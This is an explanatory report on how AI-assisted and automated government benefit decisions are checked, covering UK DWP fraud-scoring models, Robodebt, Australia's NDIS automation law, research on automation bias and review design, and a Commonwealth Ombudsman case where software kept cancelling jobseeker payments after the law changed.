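# Independent review of AI-assisted government decisions and the choice of oversight body

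## What AI-assisted government decisions are and who can check them

Governments use software to help decide who receives benefits, care and visas, and who pays a penalty. The software ranges from a short list of fixed rules to models that learn from past cases. In *Algorithmic Government*, a discussion paper from a New Zealand think tank, Henderson and Scrimgeour (2026) list benefit decisions, chatbots and document drafting among the uses of such software. They cite an analysis of 250 European cases, in which agencies used AI mostly to deliver services and run their own offices, and seldom to make policy. They expect failures to appear first in this routine administration because it affects so many people.

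In an automated decision, software determines the outcome without a person deciding the case. In an AI-assisted decision, an official decides, or appears to decide, using a score, ranking, recommendation or draft from software. Official usage is often looser. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026), for example, applies the term "automated decision-making" to any digital technology that assists a decision. The narrower terms are more useful to someone checking a decision, because if it was assisted, they need to find out what the official did with the software's output as well as examine the software.

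### One claim, from application to outcome

People who apply for Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance if they need money before their first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25.

The Department for Work and Pensions uses software early in its handling of Universal Credit advances, to choose which requests staff examine. According to *DWP: Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, a model scores each request for its probability of fraud and refers the high-risk ones to a member of staff, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. The department mixes in requests from a control group, and does not tell staff the score or that a model made the referral. The department says a human makes every payment decision, but the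 same record mentions requests "approved automatically", so an official may never look at a request that the model does not flag.

Software can also collect facts. In October 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions issued its first notice requiring banks to check accounts that receive certain benefits against eligibility rules, such as those on savings or time spent abroad. The department's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* describes a flag from a bank as a prompt for further enquiries, not a sign of wrongdoing.

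A tool that makes recommendations has a more direct influence on the outcome. For a different benefit, Employment and Support Allowance, a DWP tool matches the medical conditions that claimants report, and an official then reviews the case and decides. GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions* reports that the tool predicts correctly 87% of the time, has handled over 780,000 cases since July 2020 and has saved 42,500 hours of staff time, or a little over three minutes a case. The department stresses that staff do not simply accept the result, but The Independent reported that the department's own risk assessment considered whether the tool makes the official's decision less meaningful.

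Software can then make the decision by applying the rules and setting the amount. In an older answer to Parliament, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, DWP said that it used automated decision-making in some services but did not use AI for it, and that every benefit process had a review or appeal built in. The last step is the letter, which software can produce by filling in the name and amount on a template, or by using a text-generating model to draft the explanation. Many claimants will have only this letter to help them decide whether to challenge the outcome, so a vague or wrong one can prevent any later check.

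### Fixed rules, learned scores and generated text

Fixed-rule automation follows rules that a person wrote, such as flagging an account if savings exceed the limit. The same facts always give the same result. A reviewer who obtains the rule can read it and compare it with the legislation.

In machine learning, by contrast, developers supply past cases with known outcomes, and a program fits a formula that links features of a case to its outcome. The advances model learned from earlier advance requests in this way and now sorts new ones into high risk or not. Nobody wrote the formula by hand, and a reviewer may learn very little from reading it. Better evidence is how often the scores turn out to be right, and for which groups they are wrong. Agencies can also use such scores to help people. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*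 describes a model that picks out child maintenance payments at risk of breaking down so that caseworkers can step in. DWP estimates that this keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears.

Text-generating models can summarise a file or draft reasons for a decision, but they may give different text for the same facts and can include statements that nothing in the file supports. A reviewer therefore needs the source documents and the original draft as well as the finished letter. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that these models have also drastically increased the workload of many of the courts, tribunals and complaints bodies that check government decisions.

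A simple rule can be more dangerous than a learned model. If a rule applies to N cases and gives the wrong result in a share p of them, it produces N × p wrong decisions, however simple it is. In the case of Carer's Allowance, a UK benefit for people who look after someone, the fault was in written guidance rather than software. Between April 2015 and September 2025, the guidance on averaging irregular earnings did not match the law. According to the ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2026), DWP expects to recheck over 200,000 cases and may reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers, or about one in eight. By comparison, the advances model led to about 7,000 refusals in three years, according to Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026), and an official had confirmed each one.

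Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme for recovering welfare overpayments between 2015 and 2019, also relied on averaging. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the scheme used tax data that gave only annual totals. The software divided the year's income evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while on benefits. People received a debt unless they could disprove the average, which often required payslips from several years earlier, although the average was not lawful proof that they owed anything. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated in 2017, but averaging continued until November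 2019, when the government conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt of this kind had no legal basis. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at about A$1.73 billion, against some 433,000 people. A royal commission, which is a government-appointed inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

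### The 2026 test of a model that selects Universal Credit claims

Robodebt's software produced the debt figure itself. In Britain, DWP confirmed in 2026 that it was testing a machine-learning model at an earlier stage, finding Universal Credit cases to review, where the software's influence is harder to see. These Targeted Case Reviews check that people receive the correct amount. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that DWP may suspect a claimant is getting too much or too little. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts Universal Credit overpayments in 2025-26 at £6.7 billion, or 8.5% of spending on the benefit. DWP already used automation and data matching to find cases before the test, according to *DWP's Targeted Case Review* by the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity.

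Staff still decide whether a claim is correct and whether a payment changes. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that Dame Sarah Healey, DWP's most senior official, said existing safeguards and equality standards would apply and the department would consider alternatives if the model performed poorly. Some selection criteria will stay confidential to protect the benefit system.

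In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the figures varied by protected characteristic, such as age or race. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the answer that DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", so Spencer received none of the figures. The answer is compatible with the test as long as a Targeted Case Review, which checks whether a payment is right, does not count as a fraud investigation.

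Selection matters even when the official who then reviews the claim is careful, because a selected claimant has to prove an entitlement that others keep without question. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School, found that 21% of reviews identify a payment error, compared with the roughly 30% DWP had assumed. Nearly four in five people therefore go through a review that finds no error. That figure describes the programme, not the new model. A model that selected claims more accurately would spare people whose claims are correct, which is a good reason to test one. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, who interviewed 22 claimants after their reviews for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), expect the scheme to reach millions.

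DWP's own fairness assessment of the older advances model, as described by Trendall, found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, while officials rejected the referred requests at an equivalent rate for both groups. The extra referrals may therefore reflect a real difference in risk. That explanation does not work for claimants aged 35 and over, who were also more likely to be referred but whose referrals were less likely to be correct. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected and undertook to retrain it. Age was the only protected characteristic that DWP could fully test.

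An official can clear a claimant but cannot undo the selection. Under the advances arrangement, the official does not know that a model made the selection. This is sensible because a visible score might sway the official's judgement. As a result, however, the official cannot mention the model when giving reasons, and a claimant who appeals may not know that there is a model to question.

### The layers of checking

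An oversight body is independent if its head does not take direction from ministers on what to investigate or what to find. It is statutory if legislation created it, so a minister cannot normally close it or cut back its legal powers without returning to parliament. A consultant may work independently but still lose all access when the contract ends. The National Audit Office, which audits UK public spending, is both independent and statutory. Its head is an Officer of the House of Commons and is not a civil servant.

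A claimant who disagrees with a decision normally begins with the agency's internal review. In the UK, this step is called mandatory reconsideration and must come before any appeal to a tribunal, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *PIP administrative exercise for MM*. A second official reviews the decision and can change it, but generally works from the same guidance as the first, so the review doesn't catch errors in the guidance. A reviewer who followed the Carer's Allowance guidance at any time in those ten years would have confirmed the wrong debt.

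The next check is merits review, in which the claimant appeals to a tribunal that reconsiders the case and can substitute its own decision. In Australia, the Administrative Review Tribunal does this. It is the country's largest administrative tribunal, according to its president, Kyrou (2026). A tribunal reviews only the cases people bring, so it never hears from someone who pays a false debt because the letter looked official. A successful appeal also doesn't stop the agency from using the software on everyone else. Members of the tribunal's predecessor set aside Robodebt debts from 2017 onwards, but the agency kept using income averaging.

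In judicial review, a court considers only whether the decision was lawful. The person affected, or sometimes an organisation with a sufficient interest, brings the case, which usually requires lawyers and money. The court can set the decision aside and send it back, but it does not ordinarily award the benefit itself. Its interpretation of the law also affects other cases. MM, a 2019 UK Supreme Court ruling on disability benefit, illustrates this effect, although it was an appeal on a point of law rather than a judicial review. After the ruling, DWP reviewed 350,000 past cases and made 48,000 back payments worth £270 million, according to its statement in Parallel Parliament (2026). The exercise began in September 2021 and took just over four years.

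A court cannot see what the agency failed to record. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) draws on the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron to warn that automated tools can leave records too thin for judges to scrutinise. In Australia, the tribunal and much of the modern law of judicial review grew out of the Kerr Committee's 1971 report. Ng, in *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State*, asks whether institutions from that period still suit automated decisions.

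A system review examines the rules, data, software and procedures behind many decisions. An agency can review itself, a minister can commission outsiders, and an auditor or ombudsman may be able to investigate without a complaint. Australia's aged care assessment algorithm has been reviewed four times. System reviews can expose faults that no claimant would notice. Since 2018-19, the National Audit Office has objected that the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) blames claimants for failing to declare other benefits that its own records show. Across the benefits DWP measured in 2025-26, failure to count these other benefits as income led to £62 million in overpayments.

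System reviewers usually recommend changes rather than alter individual payments, and agencies can be slow to act. The auditor has qualified DWP's accounts for 38 years running because of fraud and error. Reviewers also depend on what the agency measures and discloses. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which oversees the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into nationality and the advances model, sought assurance from DWP, and closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action (IMA, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). Sometimes the reviewer does not know that a system exists. *The Future of Administrative Discretions*, a judge's speech from March 2023 (Federal Court of Australia), notes that there is no effective way to track these tools. The New South Wales Ombudsman had to commission a report to find out which ones agencies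 were using.

A parliamentary committee can open its own inquiry, question officials in public and recommend changes, but it cannot alter anyone's decision or order a department to switch off a model. In February 2026 the UK's Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, asked DWP to report each year on how often it uses its new powers over bank data and with what impact (*DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*). The department can refuse such requests, and Civil Service World's *DWP rejects call for 'more ambitious' fraud and error reduction target* reports one refusal. PublicTechnology's *Parliament pushes DWP for info on impact of AI on benefit claims* covers an earlier refusal that directly concerned AI. The committee wanted figures on how data analytics and machine learning affected claimants, and DWP declined to publish them because fraudsters might exploit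 the details. Meg Hillier, who then chaired the committee, wrote back to dispute that the figures would increase the risk of fraud.

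## Reviewing a single decision

A parliamentary committee can press a department about its software, but a person who has lost a benefit needs someone to review their own case. Avola, for example, is a tool that helps Dutch caseworkers decide who qualifies for benefits. The public algorithm register lists it as decision support, with the final say left to the caseworker. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which Avola's automatic check of government records fails, the caseworker doesn't notice, and someone who qualifies is refused. A reviewer with the right information and powers could quickly fix an ordinary fault like this.

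### From notice to correction

The claimant first needs to know that software played a part in the decision. According to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, people are often unaware that AI affects them, and gaps in regulation leave some without redress. A letter saying only that the conditions were not met would give the Avola claimant no reason to suspect a failed records check.

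The letter also has to give reasons: the facts the agency relied on and the legal rule it applied to them. A claimant can answer "our records show no address in this municipality" with a document, but can do little if the letter says only "not eligible". In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) argue that an explanation should equip a person to seek review. Without one, they write, the burden of proof shifts to the individual, as it did under Robodebt. They also cite the Australian Tax Office, which sent up to 200,000 automated letters about old tax debts without explaining how the debts had arisen, and later apologised.

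The reviewer then needs a record of how the agency reached the decision, starting with the inputs. In the Avola case, the inputs are whatever each government database returned, including any error message. If the agency kept only the final result, the reviewer can't distinguish a failed lookup from a person missing from the register.

The record should also identify the version of the rules or model in use when the decision was made. For example, the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) to a disability bill gives 1 December 2026 as the start of a 90-day limit for claiming payments. Anyone reviewing a refused claim from around that date needs to know which limit the program applied. If an agency retrains a learned model and discards the old version, it can no longer reproduce the old version's scores.

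Finally, the reviewer needs the output as the official saw it and some record of what the official did next. A log entry reading "approved" doesn't show whether the official studied the medical evidence or clicked through in seconds. Records of which documents the official opened, how long they spent, and their written reason for agreeing or disagreeing are better evidence.

With this record, the reviewer can make a fresh decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) explains that Australia's tribunal "stands in the shoes" of the original decision-maker and looks at all the evidence available, including evidence the agency never had. It must reach the correct decision or, where the law allows more than one, the preferable one. In the Avola claimant's case, the reviewer would check the register directly or accept a certificate from the municipality. This kind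 of review can take a long time. Between July 2023 and May 2024, the median case against Australia's disability agency took 26 weeks at the tribunal, and the median immigration case took 127 weeks.

To correct a wrong decision, the agency has to send a new letter, pay any arrears, cancel debts that followed from the error and repair the data so that the next automatic check does not repeat it. It should also tell the people who maintain the software about the error. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated four agencies and found that most had no agency-wide way of learning from tribunal outcomes. In many cases the agency sent in documents but did not attend the hearing. In August 2024 a tribunal decision known as FTXB cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated certain debts. Two months later the department announced it would review the affected debts using its own interpretation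 of the law instead of the tribunal's.

### Where the review breaks down

To review a decision, a second official may run the same software again. If the software applies a fixed rule to the same inputs, it will give the same answer, so the match is no evidence that the first answer was right. If a text-generating model gives a different answer, the reviewer still doesn't know which one is right.

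Brennan and colleagues fear that something similar will happen in Australian disability assessments. The government plans to base support plans on an interview assisted by a tool called I-CAN version 6. As they describe the plan, staff could no longer amend the funding and supports the tool generates, and could only request a new assessment with different inputs. On their reading of the proposed rules, the tribunal would also lose its power to vary a plan directly and could only order another assessment, so a successful appeal would send the person back to the tool.

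Other reviewers can see that a result is wrong but have no power to override it. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that Australian aged care assessors were in this position. In late November 2026, a Senate committee called for a change in the law, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*.

Reviewers sometimes follow the software even when they have the evidence and the power to overrule it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* suggests that a tool like Avola may encourage this bias because caseworkers believe it merely applies the law, and so assume it is free of the data problems that affect learned models.

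### How well people catch software errors

Researchers have known about automation bias for decades. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 1999 work by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when automation was present. In a 2020 experiment, dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI.

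Research on criminal courts is closer to government decisions. In 2019 Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files, some with an algorithmic risk score and some without. Two reviews published in 2026 disagree about whether the score made people more accurate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that it did not. *Man and machine* reports that it did, but that people with the score still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Both reviews report that the score affected Black and white defendants differently.

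But people do not always defer. *Man and machine* also cites a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. In another study, judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and several other studies found that people often overrode AI recommendations.

These percentages don't measure how well people catch errors. A judge who follows a tool 70% of the time may be rejecting its worst recommendations or its best ones. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, has the same problem. It varied the applicant's race and sex, the AI's recommendation and the degree of bias, and measured automation bias as the rate at which participants agreed with the AI. That rate counts sensible agreement with a correct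 recommendation as bias. The experiment also measured accuracy, which is more informative for anyone designing a review.

A better test separates the cases where the software is right from those where it is wrong. Let *e* be the share of results that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct results that the reviewer wrongly overturns. In a yes-or-no decision, the error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Suppose the software is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, and the reviewer catches half of these errors but wrongly overturns 3% of the correct results. Review leaves 2.5 errors and adds about 2.9, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 5.4%. When the software is usually right, review reduces errors only if the reviewer very rarely overturns correct results.

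Overrides can also introduce bias. *Man and machine* cites Stevenson and Doleac (2024), who found that a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment predicted when judges would depart from a tool's sentencing advice, and that being Black was associated with a longer sentence. In other research, a subset of judges outperformed the tool, apparently by using information it did not have. The power to override is most valuable to people who have relevant information that the software lacks.

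More time and better access to information may not be enough either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people checked answers from an AI system that they knew was usually, but not always, right. In the first, showing arguments for both possible answers helped people when the AI was wrong, but did not improve their accuracy overall. In the second, people became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it online, even when that answer was wrong. A reviewer who starts from the software's answer tends to find support for it. Forming a view from the evidence before looking at the output is safer, and the UK's practice of hiding fraud scores from benefit staff works on the same principle.

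Experiments that last an hour may also miss changes over months. Stevenson found in 2018 that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a new risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. Benefits officials could drift the other way and stop checking recommendations after seeing a thousand correct ones. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers how to design experiments for people who use the same tool repeatedly, as agency officials normally do.

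Having a human involved therefore tells us little about how good a check is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out two conditions for meaningful control. The system must respond to the human's reasons, and there must be an identifiable person who understood the system, could influence it and is responsible for what it did. Control fails the first condition if an official signs whatever the tool produces, and the second if the manager responsible on paper cannot change the system. When reporters asked about I-CAN version 6, a spokesperson for the disability agency said it was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would conduct the assessments. Brennan and colleagues disagree because those assessors would have no real power over the outcome.

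### Quality review at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals

Agencies often respond to doubts about individual decisions by adding a quick internal check. Some of the best evidence on such checks comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, a US body whose judges rule on veterans' benefits claims. People, not software, made these decisions, but an agency would check AI-assisted decisions in much the same way.

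For nearly 15 years the Board selected 5–10% of its judges' draft opinions at random for quality review. Full-time staff attorneys read these drafts. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the opinion before the Board issued it. The programme aimed to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of cases that came back after an appeal.

The random selection of drafts for review made this a natural experiment. The reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike except for the review, so any later difference in appeals or reversals would be an effect of it. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues compared the two groups using internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. If the selection rate held throughout, the attorneys read between 30,000 and 60,000 of them. One of the researchers, David Ames, had been head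 of the Board's quality review office, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System*.

The review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. The estimates were precise because there were so many cases, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large benefit. Drawing on the Board's internal records, the researchers argue that the review had little effect because the programme's measure of "accuracy" conflicted with correcting errors. An office that reports an accuracy rate looks worse each time it records a mistake, so it has a reason to define mistakes narrowly. The Board reported that more than 90% of its decisions were accurate, while the court above it sent back or overturned most of those that veterans appealed. Ho and Marcus conclude in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the programme gave the Board no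 incentive to improve and Congress no meaningful measure of the Board's performance.

The Board had qualified reviewers, a random sample and a chance to correct decisions before they took effect, which is more than most quick internal checks have. Its experience suggests that an agency should judge such a check by whether reviewed decisions survive appeal more often than unreviewed ones, rather than by the accuracy rate the check itself produces. The agency should define an error in the same way as the court or tribunal that hears appeals. The official who reports the accuracy rate should not be the one who benefits from a high score. After the study, GAO, the US Congress's auditor, examined the Board's quality assurance data for 2019 to 2022 and made four recommendations.

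### Why appeals do not reveal the error rate

The court's figures covered only decisions that veterans had appealed. People who appeal differ from those who don't, so these figures did not show the Board's true error rate either.

Few people appeal. Australia's disability agency deals with hundreds of thousands of people, but the tribunal received only 3,593 cases about the agency's decisions in the eleven months to May 2024. These appeals are free, while some others cost between A$1,121 and A$3,496. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that people may still lack the resources, capacity or knowledge to appeal. People are far more likely to appeal if they have an advocate, a large sum at stake and a decision letter with a clear mistake than if they are ill and the letter is vague.

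Brennan and colleagues report that in 2024-25 the disability agency's decision changed in 73% of tribunal cases. The figure supports their claim that tribunal review is an essential safeguard, but it does not mean that 73% of the agency's decisions were wrong. Two agencies can have the same appeal results and very different error rates. Suppose each makes 100,000 decisions and faces 1,000 appeals, of which 730 succeed. If 73% of the people who received wrong decisions from the first agency appealed, it made 1,000 wrong decisions, an error rate of 1%. If only 2% of those who received wrong decisions from the second agency appealed, it made 36,500, an error rate of 36.5%.

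A changed decision is not always evidence of an error, because the tribunal may have seen a medical report that did not exist when the agency decided, or the two sides may have settled. Errors in the claimant's favour hardly ever reach a tribunal, because the claimant has no reason to appeal. According to Brennan and colleagues, the Australian National Audit Office estimated that the system for calculating age pensions underpaid people by A$1.33 billion and overpaid them by A$3.67 billion between July 2021 and June 2024.

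Changes in the number of appeals are equally hard to interpret. New disability cases at the tribunal rose by 77% in 2024-25, which could mean worse decisions, more decisions or better-informed claimants. Language models also make appeals easier to write, and Boughey blames them for much of the extra work at tribunals. To estimate the error rate, a reviewer needs a random sample of all decisions, including unchallenged ones, that is large enough to find rare errors.

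### Automated judgement in Australia's disability scheme

In 2026, Australia's parliament debated a bill that raised several of these problems at once. The bill would amend the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which spends over A$50 billion a year on support for people with permanent and significant disability. One part of the bill lets the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme arrange for computer programs to take administrative action. This includes "evaluative determinations", which the bill defines as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind.

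The definition of an evaluative determination covers simple checks as well as judgements about how much care a person needs. For example, the agency may pay a claim only if the chief executive is "satisfied" that it meets certain requirements, such as arriving on time and in the right form. Because being satisfied is a state of mind, even checking a date counts as an evaluative determination.

To automate an evaluative determination, the chief executive must publish a standard operating procedure instrument, which lists particular circumstances and the outcome that must always follow from each. The circumstances have to be objective enough for a program to detect, and any case outside the list goes to a person. In an example from the Parliament of Australia memorandum, a program could approve cheap assistive technology that is on an approved list and fits the participant's plan.

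The bill initially allows automation under four provisions, which concern claims, payments, maximum prices and the grouping of supports in older plans. The minister can add others through an instrument that parliament can strike down. Before adding a provision that involves evaluative decisions, the minister must be satisfied that automating them is appropriate.

The government's main reason is that the agency handles over 660,000 claims a day and cannot process them by hand. Ministers also argue that the published procedures leave truly discretionary cases to people, and that appeal rights stay the same because the law treats a computer program's action as the chief executive's own. Decisions that were open to merits review before are still open to it.

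Brennan and colleagues do not object to all automation in the scheme, but they know of no earlier Australian law that expressly authorises software to exercise discretion. Their university, UTS (2026), published a further warning in June that discretionary decisions are more dangerous to automate because they have no single right answer. New Zealand took a narrower approach to its own welfare bill, which passed in May. According to the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the ministry will automate only straightforward decisions that require no discretion.

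The dispute about review is mainly about who can correct the software's results. If a result is not "correct or preferable", the chief executive can substitute another and backdate it, but cannot delegate this power. Brennan and colleagues expected a bottleneck because ordinary staff could not use the power and the chief executive would have no duty to consider a request. They also worried that the chief executive, as the official decision-maker, could not conduct an internal review. The bill as amended by the House of Representatives expressly allows the chief executive to do so. The government sees substitution as an extra safeguard that does not replace review.

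That answer is fair for decisions that carry a right of appeal. For other decisions, the bill creates no new right, so the person can only complain or hope the chief executive steps in. National Legal Aid told the Senate inquiry that existing NDIS law offers no review when the agency wrongly raises a debt, according to abilityNEWS's *Lawyers demand the right to challenge NDIS automations*.

The requirement to notify people is also limited. Only where the law already requires a notice must the agency say that a program took the action. The action remains valid even if the agency forgets to say so, or if the chief executive fails to take reasonable steps to ensure that the program acts lawfully. Ministers defend these clauses as protection against uncertainty over thousands of daily decisions, and say that judicial review remains available. But a claimant could not overturn a decision merely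 by proving that the agency had failed to test the software.

The agency's annual report must describe the kinds of automated action that the chief executive found to be wrong. It does not have to give the number of such actions, so readers will not be able to calculate an error rate from it.

In July the House amended the NDIS bill to require details of certain automated arrangements to be published at least seven days before they begin, as the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) explains. The Senate's amendments of 18 August covered many subjects, from fraud offences to plan reassessments, but the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists none on automation. Some of them now require the agency to tell people that a debt exists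 and why, give participants 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the money. The department's summary mentions no new right to appeal against a debt.

The bill is now law, and the Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as in force (Act No. 66 of 2026). abilityNEWS reported that it received Royal Assent on 20 August, and the automation provisions were due to start seven days later. An independent review must examine the effect on appeal rights. The explanatory memorandum gives October 2027 as the date of the review, but the department's July fact sheet gives 2029.

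## Reviewing a whole decision system

The independent review of the NDIS law will be a system review, because it will have to examine the programs and published procedures behind individual plans and debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman carried out a review of this kind in 2025. Software had been cancelling jobseekers' payments automatically for more than two years, although the law required a person to consider each case first. Appeals had not exposed the fault, which lawyers noticed while advising on something else.

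### The steps of a system review

The reviewer first sets the scope by specifying which decisions, dates and sections of the law the review will cover. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Work Practice Manual* tells staff to look for topics in complaint trends, news reports and disclosures by agencies, and notes that even one complaint can point to a wider fault. Staff may meet the agency beforehand to learn about the topic, but must not let the agency influence the scope. The review's findings cover only the decisions within its scope, even if the same software makes others.

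The reviewer then needs the law, with the start date of each amendment; the business rules (the written instructions that programmers turn into software); the code and the log of changes to it; and the complaints people have made. These documents show what the agency meant the software to do and when it last changed the software. If the law changed in April and the log has no entry for that year, the reviewer has reason to check whether the software still applies the old law. Documents are a poor guide to how officials use a system day to day, so reviewers also interview staff. The manual warns that junior staff may speak less frankly in front of executives, and tells investigators to control who is in the room. Under the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Investigations Policy* (2023), investigators can also use a formal power to compel documents and answers, though the Attorney-General can block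 particular information on public interest grounds.

Next, the reviewer compares the software with the statute line by line. Every condition in the statute needs a step in the software or the office procedure that applies it, and every step in the software needs a legal basis, which Robodebt's income averaging lacked. A program can cancel a payment if the statute uses "must" for what an official does once certain facts are established, but if it uses "may", someone has to consider whether to cancel. The comparison can show that a rule in the software is unlawful before anyone opens a case file, but not how many people the rule affected. Only a court can settle a real dispute about what the statute means.

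Testing fills some of that gap. The reviewer can take real cases, work out the right result from the evidence, and check whether the software reached it. The reviewer can also construct cases that sit close to a legal boundary, such as a jobseeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up the same afternoon. One constructed case can prove that a fault exists, but measuring how often it happens requires a sample of real cases that represents the whole caseload.

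The reviewer should also compare results between groups. As with the UK advances model, a difference in how often results are wrong is more informative than a difference in how often the software flags or refuses people. Even a difference in wrong results only shows where to investigate, because the cause may be the software, the data, an official or something that happened long before the claim. The reviewer may be unable to make the comparison if the agency never recorded disability or ethnicity.

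The reviewer hears the agency's reply before publishing. The Ombudsman sends the agency the draft report as a PDF it can't edit, and invites it to correct errors of fact and respond to the recommendations. The agency may know of a safeguard that investigators missed, but it can't negotiate the findings. The people affected, and other agencies with similar software, can then learn from the published report what went wrong. The reviewer later has to rerun the failed tests, because an agency's promise to fix a fault is not evidence that it has done so.

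### Four questions that need different experts

A system can be lawful without being accurate, fair between groups or well run. Suppose software checks a claimant's savings against the legal limit. It may apply the right limit and still refuse eligible people because the bank data is out of date. It may be right 99% of the time, but make most of its errors on people who share an account with a relative. And an agency that gets all of this right today may have no way to notice when parliament changes the limit.

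An administrative lawyer can judge whether the software follows the statute. Measuring its accuracy requires a statistician and someone who can establish the right answer in each case, such as an experienced caseworker or, for care needs, a clinician. A statistician can also find gaps between groups, but needs a lawyer to say which gaps the law allows and people from those groups to help explain them. They may know, for example, why letters don't reach a remote community. Auditors and software engineers assess whether the system is well run by checking who can change the code, who tests it and who has to act when it fails.

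### A change in the law that never reached the software

Australia has used the Targeted Compliance Framework since July 2018 to penalise jobseekers who miss compulsory tasks, such as applying for jobs or attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia pays the benefits and applies the penalties. Private employment firms, known as providers, set most people's tasks and record missed ones as demerits. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements. Anyone it judges capable enters the Penalty Zone. There, a first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment and a second costs two weeks' payment. A third leads to cancellation, after which the person goes four weeks without payment and has to apply again.

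Until April 2022, the law said that the department's secretary "must" impose the penalty on anyone who had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. In practice, a Services Australia official considered the excuse. If the official rejected it, they recorded the failure on the computer, and if it was the third, the software cancelled the payment.

On 8 April 2022 an amendment replaced "must" with "may". Officials now had to consider whether cancellation was the right response, even if the person had no reasonable excuse. The government gave the late arrival at a morning appointment as an example of when they might decide against it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that the agencies changed neither the software nor how officials used it. Officials kept recording failures, and the software kept cancelling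 payments at once, without anyone considering whether cancellation was the right response.

The agencies had a chance to notice the problem a year earlier. In April 2021 DEWR sent Services Australia a draft of the bill and described the change as adding flexibility. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to meet. After a meeting four days later, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Inside DEWR, the policy team thought the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood the amendment, which had never been designed to support automation. The Ombudsman accepted that this was a small part of a large bill prepared at speed, but argued that the haste made another agency's query even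 more important.

Later checks also failed to establish whether the automated decisions were lawful. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, but could not satisfy the Ombudsman that these tests covered the law. Services Australia had a quality system for finding decisions that the law did not support, but that system rested on the assumption that the law supported automatic cancellation.

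In September 2023, external lawyers advising DEWR on a separate issue raised the problem. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July, leaving jobseekers to bear the risk until then. It didn't brief the Ombudsman until late November. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped as soon as it learned of the risk, but concluded that DEWR should have acted without delay once it had the March draft.

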